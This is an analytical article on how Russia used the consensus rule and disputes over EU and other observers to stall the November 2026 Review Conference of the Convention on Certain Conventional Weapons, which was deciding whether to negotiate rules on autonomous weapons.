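# Russia's procedural blockade at the November 2026 review conference on conventional weapons

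## The weapons convention and the decision due in November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. Its 128 parties (formally, High Contracting Parties) met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for the Seventh Review Conference. The main question was whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The parties decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes without a vote and only if no party objects.

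Russia withheld its consent on two matters. On the first day it blocked the agenda in a dispute over when the European Union and other observers (states and organisations that attend without being parties) could speak. On the last night it refused any text containing the word "negotiate". The conference ended with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument, meaning an agreed international text that may or may not be legally binding.

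### A framework with five protocols

The convention's rules on weapons are in its protocols, which are legally binding agreements attached to it. The convention itself covers scope, membership and amendment, and bans no weapons. A state joins by accepting the convention and at least two protocols, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Magnus Løvold (2026) points out in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Løvold reports on the convention for Lex International, an organisation that advocates a treaty on autonomous weapons.

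| Protocol | Subject | Adopted | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Non-detectable fragments | October 1980 | Bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot find in the body |
| II | Mines, booby-traps and other devices | October 1980; amended May 1996 | Limits where and how forces may lay them |
| III | Incendiary weapons | October 1980 | Bans their use against civilians and restricts their use near them |
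| IV | Blinding laser weapons | October 1995 | Bans lasers designed to blind people permanently |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | November 2003 | Requires parties to clear unexploded and abandoned munitions after fighting ends |

The parties to the CCW extended the convention to civil wars in 2001 and adopted Protocol V in 2003. The protocol entered into force in 2006 and created new duties to record what munitions a force has used, to share that information, and to mark and clear what is left. The claim in press coverage of the November conference that the CCW had made no new weapons law in 30 years is therefore wrong if taken literally. Paul Hannon, a reader commenting beneath Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), made a similar complaint, that the body had achieved "nothing of substance since 1995".

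Protocol V is about cleaning up after a war and does not forbid or limit the use of any weapon. The parties last agreed to such a limit in May 1996, when they tightened the protocol on mines. The last new kind of weapon they added to the convention was the blinding laser, in 1995. They have since tried to agree on further limits, including on mines other than anti-personnel mines. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, New Zealand called these mines "unfinished business from two decades ago", when the parties had last considered proposals for a protocol.

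### Autonomous weapons and the expert talks

The pilot of an ordinary armed drone watches a video feed, picks a target and decides to fire. An autonomous weapon, once a person has launched it, uses sensors and software to select a target and fire. The term for such weapons in CCW documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, is a much-cited example. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used weapons of this type against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but its report left unclear whether any of them had chosen a target by itself. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) said a UN panel report from that month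 had given the Geneva talks new urgency. By late 2026 the evidence had grown but was still patchy. Løvold pointed to reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons, while activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press dispatch, said the weapons had been used in select instances but not rolled out widely.

The CCW parties took up the subject in 2013, when they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following spring. Two more meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016. The 2016 meeting recommended that the Fifth Review Conference consider setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body that, despite its name, is open to every party. The conference set up the group in December 2016. The group first met in 2017, and in 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international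 humanitarian law (the law on the conduct of war) applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

The next Review Conference, in December 2021, could have turned this work into a treaty negotiation. It ended "without a conclusive agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, and the parties agreed only to keep talking.

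In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE a more specific mandate. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on the parties' annual meeting reproduces the mandate, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Elements" meant building blocks, short of a finished treaty text, and "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group was to meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference, preferably finishing its work before the end of 2025.

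The group's work took until September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a draft of the elements, known as the "rolling text", in 2024 and revised it over successive sessions. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

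The group adopted its report in the small hours of Saturday 5 September 2026, at the end of its last session. In den Bosch presented it to the parties a few days later, in a session for which the United Nations also published a machine-made transcript. As he described them, the agreed elements

- characterise the weapons in question,
- affirm that humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations,
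- require human judgement and control sufficient to comply with the law,
- list measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and
- deal with responsibility and accountability.

In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Austria, which wanted a treaty, said the outcome fell well below its expectations because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, with important paragraphs deleted. It still regarded the elements as a solid basis for negotiation. Russia also welcomed the report, which is understandable because the report did not settle what would come next. It recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group should continue. The group's 2023 mandate ended with the report, so the group would have no further instructions if the conference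 agreed on nothing.

### What a Review Conference does

The parties to the CCW meet every year, but those meetings mostly deal with budgets, reports and the next year's calendar. A Review Conference, held every five years according to Swissinfo, examines the whole convention and sets its direction until the next one. Several of the turning points above came at Review Conferences. The first adopted the blinding-laser ban and tightened the mine protocol, the second extended the convention to civil wars, and the fifth created the GGE. The parties can also adopt new law at an ordinary annual meeting, as they did with Protocol V.

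The conference divides its work between a plenary and two main committees, all open to every party. Only the plenary can adopt decisions for the conference. According to the programme that the United Nations (2021) issued for the previous round, Main Committee I reviews how the convention and its existing protocols are working. Main Committee II considers proposals for additional protocols and the question of autonomous weapons, so it was responsible for drafting a new mandate for the GGE. Each committee reports to the plenary, which adopts the final documents on the last day. Smaller committees check delegates' credentials and refine the wording of drafts.

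The provisional agenda for the November 2026 conference had 21 items. The third was to adopt the agenda, and the fourth was to adopt the rules of procedure, which set out how the meeting is run and who may speak. The committees' subjects came much further down. A Preparatory Committee met from 7 to 9 September to settle organisational questions and hear first views on the substance.

### To negotiate or to go on discussing

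The conference could give the GGE a mandate to negotiate binding rules or to continue discussing them. If the mandate is to negotiate, delegations would work out the text of a protocol and submit it to the parties for adoption by a fixed date. A discussion mandate would have the group keep studying the subject and reporting back, as it had since 2017. Seven states from several regions, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiations, with 25 days of talks in 2027.

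Even a mandate to negotiate would not have created law. The parties would still have had to adopt the resulting protocol by consensus, and each state could then have stayed out of it. But the history of Protocol V suggests why both sides cared so much about the word "negotiate". In December 2002 the parties told a working group to "negotiate an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without specifying that it be binding, and they adopted the protocol eleven months later.

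At the Preparatory Committee, Austria argued for negotiations. It said that states were starting to interpret the law differently, which could undermine its application, and that after ten years of talks "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". New Zealand and Sri Lanka also asked for negotiations on binding rules.

Russia answered that the law had no gap. It said that humanitarian law already applied in full to weapons using artificial intelligence, and it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expected such weapons to reduce the harm done in war, wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control them, and said that the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions". Russia had therefore stated its opposition to a negotiating mandate two months before the conference, and that opposition did not depend on the dispute about observers.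 The United States wanted a new mandate that "carries forward and builds upon" the group's report, and China wanted one acceptable to all. Both wordings leave open whether the group should negotiate.

A 2026 deadline set by UN Secretary-General António Guterres added pressure, but accounts differ on what was due by then. The Associated Press dispatch refers in one place to a deadline for launching negotiations and in another to his hopes for a legally binding deal within the year. The second is closer to his original call. In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a July 2023 policy brief, Guterres urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and he repeated the call that October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

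By the autumn of 2026 that was out of reach, because even the seven states' plan scheduled the negotiations for 2027. States could still decide on time to begin them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, told the Preparatory Committee that Guterres and Spoljaric saw the Review Conference as "the clearest path available" to such a decision. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, and the next Review Conference would normally fall in 2031.

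### Who would preside

Finding someone to run the conference took more than half a year. The post rotates among three groups of states, and it was the Eastern European Group's turn, but the group gave up its right to nominate. At their annual meeting on 12 November 2025, the parties passed the task to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, which found no candidate either. The Western European and Others Group then nominated Julian Thöni, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, on 17 June 2026. The parties endorsed him a week later by silence procedure, in which a proposal circulates in writing and stands if nobody objects by the deadline.

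In *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Laura Varella (2025) wrote that the reluctance was unsurprising because some states had used procedural arguments at earlier meetings to prevent debate on substance, including by blocking observers. Varella monitors the CCW for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours binding rules, but the official record is consistent with this account. In September 2025 all three groups had reported that they could not find a chair for that year's annual meeting. Arthur Kafeero of Uganda eventually took the job on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one and hold no general debate, and it lasted 31 minutes.

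Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, was chosen to chair Main Committee II, where delegations would draft the mandate. At the Preparatory Committee he promised to work "constructively, efficiently and impartially" and to consult delegations before November. Thöni would have to get the agenda adopted before Schialer's committee could formally begin.

### The conference week

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) covered the opening, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) covered the overrun on Friday. This account relies on Løvold for the sequence of events behind closed doors.

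- Monday 16 November: Thöni opens the conference and Russia blocks adoption of the agenda.
- Tuesday 17 November: Pakistan tells the conference that it faces "one defining decision", on which the convention's credibility depends.
- Thursday 19 November: by evening, square brackets, the sign of disputed wording, surround every operative part of a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028.
- Friday 20 November: on the last scheduled day, delegates consider a "framework protocol" in a closed meeting, and the talks run past their deadline.
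- Saturday 21 November: by 3:30 in the morning "elaborate" has replaced "negotiate", and the parties agree to continue work until 2028.

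## How one state can stop a meeting under the convention's rules

At the start of a CCW meeting, the parties elect a president, adopt the agenda, confirm the rules of procedure and organise the work. Each decision requires consensus, so a single party can stop the meeting at any of these points, before discussion of weapons begins.

Consensus requires less agreement than unanimity. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), who work in the UN's disarmament office, count a request for a vote as an objection, but they stress that a state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text. A state can also stay outside a consensus without blocking it. At the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, one delegation thought that a decision on explosive remnants of war did too little to meet humanitarian concerns. According to the United Nations summary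 record of the tenth meeting, the delegation did not join the consensus but did not oppose adoption, and the conference noted its reasons.

A president therefore does not need to ask who is in favour. The president usually asks "May I take it that" the meeting wishes to take a particular step, a formula that recurs in the machine-generated United Nations transcript of the September 2026 Preparatory Committee. If nobody objects, the president adds "It is so decided".

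### The opening, step by step

A Review Conference begins without a president, so someone else has to open it. In 2006 a UN official did so on behalf of the Secretary-General, who keeps the convention's official text, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (2007). In 2016 a Sri Lankan diplomat did so in place of the chair of the previous annual meeting. This person asks the parties to confirm the nominee for president. The confirmation is usually a formality because the parties agree on a name months ahead, as they did with Thöni in June 2026. An objection would leave the conference with a temporary chair and no elected president to put the next questions to the parties.

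The meeting must next agree on its agenda, the list of subjects it may take up. If a party objects, the president cannot open a formal debate on any subject or propose a decision. Delegates can keep arguing about the agenda, or they can discuss the subjects informally, without being able to adopt anything.

The parties then adopt or confirm the rules of procedure, which give the president the power to run the debate and allow observers to take part. If a state objects at this step, neither the president's power nor the observers' participation has an agreed basis. The meeting also cannot easily use its rules to settle a dispute over whether to adopt them. Under the conference rules of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a separate treaty, the draft agenda and draft rules apply provisionally until the parties adopt them, which avoids this problem. The CCW's rules, at least in their 2006 version,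 have a similar provision only for credentials, which lets delegates take part while the conference checks their papers.

Once the rules are in place, the parties organise the work. In 2006 they set up the committees, divided the agenda items between them, approved a timetable and elected ten vice-presidents and the committees' officers. Until the parties do this, the committees have no assignments. In November 2026 that would mean Main Committee II could not formally draft a mandate for the GGE, which was its job.

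The general debate begins only then, and it is the observers' first chance to speak. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2025) for that year's annual meeting listed six opening items before the "general exchange of views". The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work and annotations* (2025) allotted part of one morning to all six, and then invited parties, observer states and organisations to make statements of up to three minutes. The 2006 Review Conference moved at a similar pace, opening at 10.15 and hearing its first general statements at the same meeting.

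A party can prevent a formal meeting without objecting outright, by attaching conditions to its consent. The other parties must then either accept the conditions or go without a formal meeting. According to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Russia did this at the 2024 annual meeting, and the parties met informally. At the Preparatory Committee in September 2026, Russia again attached conditions about observers to its consent. Thöni noted the conditions without accepting them and asked whether the committee wished to confirm the rules. Unlike in 2024, Russia let the decision through, and Thöni, seeing no objection, declared the matter decided.

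### What the rules provide on decisions

The rules in force are in document CCW/CONF.V/4, which the parties adopted in 2016 and have reused since. They derive from the rules of the first Review Conference. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) contains the version that the parties adopted ten years earlier, with one cross-reference corrected. Some of the wording may have changed in 2016, but the numbering seems to have stayed the same, because the right of reply is Rule 24 in the 2006 text and Thöni cited it by that number in September 2026.

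The chapter on decision-making in that text is a single sentence, Rule 34, which requires the conference to follow Article 8 of the convention in its work and its decisions. The words "consensus" and "vote" appear nowhere in the rules, and "majority" appears only in the provisions on quorum, the number of delegations that must be present.

Article 8, which covers calling conferences to amend the convention, add a protocol or review the whole treaty, does not settle the matter either. A majority of the parties can have a conference called to consider an amendment or a new protocol, so a single state cannot prevent one from meeting. But the article does not specify what majority is needed to adopt anything there. It provides only that the conference "may agree" on changes, and that the parties adopt a new protocol in the same manner as they adopted the convention.

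The consensus requirement therefore comes from practice. Before the 2006 conference adopted its rules of procedure, its president, François Rivasseau of France, drew attention to Rule 34. He stated for the record that the parties had always deliberated and negotiated by consensus and, according to the United Nations summary record, "had not taken any decision by vote". The United Nations' *Rules of procedure for annual conferences of the High Contracting Parties* (2013) explicitly provide that meetings on the amended mine protocol take decisions "in accordance with established practice under the Convention".

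Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*, wrote that many international forums can settle procedural disputes by majority vote but that the CCW cannot. He is right about the practice, but nothing in the 2006 rules forbids a vote on procedure or substance. Rule 52 even weakly suggests that a "decision" can be made over an objection. It lets the conference suspend a rule by "a decision" after 24 hours' notice, and skip the notice "if no representative objects". The drafters had little reason to add that condition if every decision already required that nobody object. But this is standard wording that also appears in the rules of UN conferences that vote, so it is thin evidence of what the CCW's parties intended.

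A party that wanted a vote would have to overcome decades of practice and Rivasseau's statement. It would also need the conference to agree on how large a majority to require, and the state it hoped to outvote could object to that too. The same state could object to adding a voting procedure to the rules, because Rule 51 requires a decision of the conference to amend them.

### One party against 127

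The table compares consensus with two common kinds of vote, assuming that all 128 parties are present, 127 want to adopt the agenda, one does not, and nobody abstains.

| Way of deciding | Needed to adopt | Enough to block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | 1 party | Not adopted |
| Two-thirds majority | 86 votes | 43 parties | Adopted, 127 to 1 |
| Simple majority | 65 votes | 64 parties | Adopted, 127 to 1 |

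Under consensus, a single objection would defeat the proposal whether ten states supported it or 100. It would pass with only ten supporters if none of the other 118 states objected.

Other states can also use the veto against Russia. If Russia proposed amending the rules to limit when the EU may speak, any of the EU's 27 members could block the amendment, since all of them are parties to the CCW. An existing rule stays in force when an attempt to amend it fails, but a new meeting has no agenda until the parties adopt one. A state that cannot get consensus for changing the treatment of observers can therefore withhold its consent to the agenda or the rules until the others agree to the change. This works best for a state that can accept the meeting's failure. In November 2026 the states that wanted negotiations could not accept it, because the GGE's mandate had run out.

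The example assumes that everyone knows how many states are on each side, but without a vote they may not. Ebo and Prizeman point out that in the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva that also works by consensus, states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects. Outsiders see only that country's objection, though several others may be relieved that it objected. The same can happen in the CCW, and a vote would at least make those states declare their positions.

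### What the president can do

Once the rules are in force, the president has considerable control over the debate. Under Rule 19 of the 2006 text, the president opens and closes meetings, gives speakers the floor, puts questions to the conference and announces its decisions. Rule 21 lets the president call speakers to order if their remarks are irrelevant to the subject under discussion, and limits anyone speaking on a procedural question to five minutes. The president "remains under the authority of the Conference" and takes no part in its decisions, though another member of the president's delegation may.

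Any representative can interrupt to raise a point of order, a complaint that the meeting is not following its rules. The president must rule on it immediately. A representative who disagrees can appeal to the conference, and the ruling stands unless the conference overrules it. In the UN General Assembly, a majority of those voting can overrule the president. The CCW's rule is very similar but does not mention a majority.

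Suppose that the EU, speaking as an observer, is discussing the war in Ukraine, a delegation complains that the speech is off the subject, and the president rules that the speaker may continue. If the conference can overrule the president only by consensus, the complaining delegation would need every other party to go along with it, including the EU's own members, so the speech would continue. At the opening of a meeting, deadlock instead favours the objecting state, which may be one reason why a state with a grievance about observers would raise it before the parties have confirmed the rules.

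A president could arguably use the same power to get past a blocked opening by ruling that the meeting may proceed, since the 2006 rules don't mention the agenda and other business waits for its adoption only by custom. But the president would be relying on rules that the parties had not yet confirmed. The move would also achieve little, because the parties have to adopt the final documents by consensus too, and the overridden state could block them later.

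States can also use the right of reply, a short statement in answer to criticism. Under Rule 24 the president must grant it to any participating state that asks, and may grant it to other participants. Russia is therefore entitled to answer criticism from the EU, but the EU needs the president's permission to answer back. The president can keep these exchanges short. In September 2026 Thöni limited replies to two minutes each and three per delegation, and held them until the end of each morning and afternoon session.

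### What Chapter X grants observers

Chapter X of the rules covers participants other than states. States that have not joined the convention may attend as observers under Rule 1. In the 2006 text, observers' rights depend on their class.

| Observer | Attending | Submitting papers | Speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with observer status at the UN, such as the EU (Rule 46) | Plenary and subsidiary bodies | The secretariat distributes their written statements to all delegations | May participate in the "deliberations" |
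| UN bodies and invited intergovernmental organisations (Rule 47) | Plenary and subsidiary bodies | As for the EU | May participate in the "deliberations" |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (Rule 48) | Plenary and subsidiary bodies | As for the EU | May participate in the "deliberations", in particular to offer its expertise |
| Non-governmental organisations (Rule 49) | Public meetings of the plenary and main committees | May make papers available at their own cost, on matters in which they have special competence | In plenary only, on such matters, if the president invites them and the plenary approves |

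The EU comes under Rule 46 because the General Assembly gave its predecessor, the European Economic Community, observer status in 1974. As an organisation of states, it could also attend by invitation under Rule 47, with the same rights.

The table does not show whether participating in deliberations includes speaking. Rules 46 to 48 do not mention speaking, and Russia maintains that Chapter X gives observers no automatic right to take the floor in plenary. But the contrast with Rule 49 suggests that the EU and the Red Cross do have this right. Under that rule, non-governmental organisations may "attend" and need the plenary's approval to speak, whereas the EU and the Red Cross may "participate", with no mention of approval. The drafters would probably not have used such different terms if they had meant both groups to need approval. Participating in a deliberation also normally means joining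 in the discussion. The EU must still ask the president for the floor, as everyone must under Rule 21.

Practice also differs from the written rules on the order of speakers, where it is less favourable to observers. Under Rule 21, the president calls on speakers in the order in which they ask to speak, and Chapter X does not put observers last. In practice, the parties speak first on each item. When Russia asked in September 2026 for the parties to speak first, Thöni replied that this was already the long-established practice. Rivasseau had likewise told the 2006 conference that it would apply the provisions on observers in the same way as the expert group that had prepared the conference. The treatment of observers, like decision-making, therefore depends partly on custom.

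The 2013 rules for the amended mine protocol repeat Chapter X almost word for word, except on the distribution of papers. They require the secretariat to circulate written statements from intergovernmental bodies, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations, but leave out organisations with UN observer status, a group that includes the EU. The omission looks like a numbering error. The 2006 draft had a wrong cross-reference in the equivalent rule, which Rivasseau corrected from the chair.

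The EU can also be heard without relying on Chapter X, because a member state can speak on its behalf. Finland did this as a party in 2006, when it made the first statement in the general debate. Limits on observers would therefore restrict the EU's own delegation, but a member state could still present the EU's views.

### Aspiration, requirement and the case for consensus

Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, which follows disarmament talks in Geneva, argues that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". In an article that Løvold quotes, Issar concludes that the system is open to "strategic exploitation" because a state that can withhold agreement gains disproportionate leverage.

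UN disarmament bodies have treated consensus both as a goal and as a requirement. According to Ebo and Prizeman, the General Assembly told the Disarmament Commission in 1978 to make every effort to reach consensus "in so far as possible", and the Commission's rules still allow votes. The Assembly told the Conference on Disarmament's predecessor to work by consensus, with no alternative. The CCW's 2006 rules contain neither instruction.

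Issar's account of a gradual shift describes states' behaviour better than it describes the rule. Rivasseau's statement shows that the parties were already doing everything by consensus in 2006, so the requirement in practice is at least that old. States have since changed what they use it for. In 2006 the parties adopted the agenda without debate, and did the same with the rules of procedure once Rivasseau had introduced them. By 2023 they could not even confirm the rules, as Reaching Critical Will complained in its *CCW Report* at the time.

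States have also long used consensus to block substantive proposals. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blamed consensus for letting a few countries prevent progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons at that year's Review Conference.

The case for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. Governments are reluctant to be outvoted on their own security, and Ebo and Prizeman report that many regard consensus as essential to reaching agreements that states will carry out. They write that it has helped the CCW attract a wide range of states, including militarily significant ones, and has brought governments that doubt the need for new rules into the talks on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China are parties to the CCW, but none has joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions,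 which other states negotiated outside it.

This is a serious argument when the decision is about a new protocol. If the parties adopted one over the objections of a weapon's main producers, those producers would not be bound unless they accepted it, so they could carry on as before. But consensus also lets the same states keep a protocol from being written at all, and Ebo and Prizeman acknowledge that it has made progress in the CCW difficult. How one weighs these two points depends largely on whether one thinks the major powers would ever agree to limits that matter. Waiting for them is worthwhile if they would, but otherwise their presence mainly gives them a chance to block a protocol.

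The argument is much weaker for an agenda or a speaking order, because no state takes on a duty to limit its weapons by letting a meeting start. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that states consider requiring consensus only for decisions of substance, which they see as particularly relevant where procedural disputes prevent substantive discussion from beginning. They add that it must be possible to tell the two kinds of decision apart, which would be hard in the case of observers. Russia's complaint concerns what the EU says about the war in Ukraine, even though the question of when the EU speaks appears procedural.

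The CCW's parties would also need consensus to adopt such a reform. If it had been in place in November 2026, a majority could have adopted the agenda on the first morning and confirmed the rules on observers, but Russia could still have blocked a mandate to negotiate.

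## What Russia demanded on observers, and the replies

In November 2023 Russia told the CCW's annual meeting that observers should speak only in informal mode, meaning outside the formal proceedings. The chair, Federico Villegas of Argentina, made several counter-proposals, but Russia accepted none, according to *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023). Russia later replaced this general demand with lists of conditions, which it revised from meeting to meeting, though its reasons hardly changed.

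### Three versions of the demand

The table compares what Russia asked for at three meetings: the parties' annual meeting in November 2024, the Preparatory Committee in September 2026, and the annual conference on the amended mine protocol on Friday 13 November 2026, three days before the Review Conference opened. The 2024 terms come from Varella. The September 2026 terms come from the machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). Løvold reported the November 2026 terms and quoted parts of them. A dash means the account of that meeting does not mention the point.

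| Clause | November 2024 | September 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When observers speak | After the parties finish all substantive agenda items | On each agenda item, after the parties | In one segment at the end of the day |
| How often | Once each | No stated limit | — |
| Status of the statement | Informal | Part of the plenary | — |
| Content | Not politicised | Not politicised, within the observer's specialism, no accusations against parties | Not politicised |
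| Working papers | Yes | Yes, with the same limits on content | — |
| If an observer breaks the terms | — | The decision confirming the rules becomes "null and void" | The whole observer segment stops if any party reports a breach |

In September 2026, Russia relaxed its terms on when observers could speak. They could speak in the plenary, on every item and more than once, whereas in 2024 each would have had a single informal statement after the real discussion was over. Russia explained that the Preparatory Committee was a technical meeting that might benefit from observers' expertise, and said the arrangement would set no precedent.

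In 2024 observers had only to avoid politics, but the September terms also required them to keep to questions "that they specialize in" and accuse no party of anything, in their papers as well as their speeches. Chapter X puts no such limit on the EU or the Red Cross. The ban covered even true accusations, so a mine-clearance organisation could have described an uncleared minefield but could not have named the party that laid it unlawfully.

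On 13 November Russia went back to demanding that observers speak at the end of the day. The conference on the mine protocol was a one-day meeting, so observers would have spoken after nearly all the business was done, much as in 2024. The effect would have been milder at the Review Conference, which was to last five days, because a segment each day would have given observers several chances to speak.

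The penalty for a breach also changed. In November 2025, at the annual conference on Protocol V, Russia had already threatened to treat the confirmation of the rules as void. The threat appears in *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации* (2025), the text of a statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy director in the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department. Under that clause, a single speech by an observer could have left the meeting without agreed rules, harming the parties as well.

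The penalty Russia demanded in November 2026 would have applied only to observers, but it would have been much easier to trigger. As Løvold describes the terms, any party could report a breach, and Russia wanted an assurance that the segment "will be stopped". The terms did not require the president or anyone else to agree that a breach had occurred. They could also have penalized observers who had done nothing wrong. If the EU had mentioned Ukraine early in the segment, the Red Cross could have lost its turn to speak about mines.

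### Whether observers have a right to the floor

Russia bases its argument on Chapter X, which it says does not "by default" give observers "any automatic possibility to take the floor" in plenary. Vorontsov adds in his statement that the chapter is extremely vague and that the parties need to clarify how it applies in practice.

Austria replied in 2024 that the chapter was clear enough, because its text shows that observers were meant to participate actively in the deliberations. It also pointed out that the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations had been instrumental in creating the convention and its protocols. The wording supports Austria on the EU and the Red Cross, but Russia has a better case on non-governmental organisations, which need the plenary's approval to speak. Their role in creating the convention is a reason to value what they know, but it does not entitle them to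 speak without that approval.

Other states relied on custom. In a joint working paper for the November 2025 annual meeting, Australia (2025) and 49 other states, including all 27 EU members, supported "the full participation of all observers in relevant deliberations" as consistent with the rules and with long practice. Russia cannot easily dismiss an argument from custom, because its power to block decisions comes from the consensus requirement, which is itself customary. If decades of practice can settle how the parties make decisions, they should also have some bearing on who may speak.

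### Whether observers have abused it

Russia's second argument is that observers have used the floor for "accusatory, politicized statements" against parties. In September 2026 Russia cited the meetings of 2022 and 2023 and called the accusations "far-fetched". It said such statements undermined the parties' work and contributed nothing constructive.

The EU did criticise Russia, so the disagreement is over whether such criticism belongs in a CCW meeting. Much of it concerned the use of weapons. According to Varella, the EU in 2024 condemned Russia's use of anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and its use of rockets, artillery shells and improvised devices against civilians in Ukraine. The amended mine protocol regulates anti-personnel mines, and a meeting of a treaty's parties is an obvious place to allege that one of them has broken it. The EU also condemned the war as a war of aggression.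 That criticism is further from the convention's subject, because the convention covers how forces fight, not whether a state was entitled to go to war.

Russia itself had raised the conduct of the war at the same meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists a Russian text on compliance with humanitarian law during the "Special Military Operation in Ukraine" as the first working paper. A year earlier, Russia had condemned Ukraine's use of landmines. Its complaint must therefore be that observers, unlike parties, have no standing to make accusations about the war, not that the war is off the subject.

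Austria argued that the parties could already deal with an improper speech by raising a point of order. It said Russia was casting "a very wide safety net" over a specific problem and doing more harm than the problem did. Russia had used such remedies itself in 2022, when it raised one point of order and took six rights of reply in two days, according to Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers, *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*.

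From Russia's point of view, though, these remedies are weak, because a reply comes only after the accusation and a point of order stops a speaker only if the president agrees. Russia wanted to prevent the statements altogether. Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, objected in November 2026 that the conditions would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The veto would be broad because Russia's terms did not define "politicised". If any party could decide for itself what counted as political, an observer would have to guess in advance what each of the 128 parties might object to.

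### Whether a meeting may attach conditions

Russia concluded that the parties could confirm the rules of procedure subject to an "understanding" about how observers would behave. Austria and Ireland replied in 2024 that the annual meeting was there to confirm the existing rules, not to discuss them again. Germany questioned whether the meeting had the authority to reinterpret the rules so significantly, since that would nearly amount to amending them. Peru made the same point.

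The no-precedent clause is a partial answer for Russia because, unlike an amendment, an understanding that lapses when the meeting ends does not change the text of the rules. But Russia asked for such an understanding at meeting after meeting, and if the parties had accepted it every time, they would in effect have had a new rule.

Germany's objection was also weaker at the Review Conference than at an annual meeting, because a Review Conference adopted the current rules in 2016 and another can amend them. Russia's difficulty in November 2026 was that it needed every other party to agree, and many did not.

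Germany and other EU members objected on different grounds that month, saying that letting one delegation end the observer segment would "upend the powers" of the president, who normally rules on a complaint before it has any effect. This was probably the best reply to the November terms, because even if Russia is right about Chapter X and the EU's speeches, a delegation that alleges misconduct should not also decide whether the allegation is true.

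Vorontsov also made the practical argument that, with time short, grouping the observers in one segment would help the parties get through their agenda. The United Kingdom objected that putting observers last "implies that they have nothing to add". Observers who speak last can only comment on a finished discussion, which is of little use if the parties want their expertise while they are still deciding.

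The time saved would also have been small. According to the 2022 speaker list, observer organisations made four of the 52 statements in that year's general debate, not counting replies and points of order. The argument about observers took up almost all of the first day of the three-day meeting in 2024. Niger said then that, as a country affected by the weapons the convention covers, it had hoped to focus on substance.

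The United States and Panama also objected to the conditions in November 2026. Until then, American support for observers had seemed to be weakening. The United States was one of 54 states that backed a working paper on their value in 2024, but it did not join the similar paper that 50 states submitted in 2025. It did share Russia's reluctance to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

### Why the EU was the main target

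Russia's conditions applied to every observer organisation, but accounts differ on which ones it was mainly targeting. Varella described the 2024 dispute as being about civil society, and noted that Russia had also tried to obstruct campaign groups in other disarmament forums. Løvold wrote in 2026 that the objection was aimed at the EU. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995.

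Russia's statements fit Løvold's account better, at least for 2026. On 13 November its delegate accused the EU of continuing to "abuse its status as an observer" by bringing politics into the meetings. A year earlier, Vorontsov had expressly included regional intergovernmental organisations among the "non-state" participants whose role he said needed clarifying. That description fits the EU much better than the Red Cross or a campaign group.

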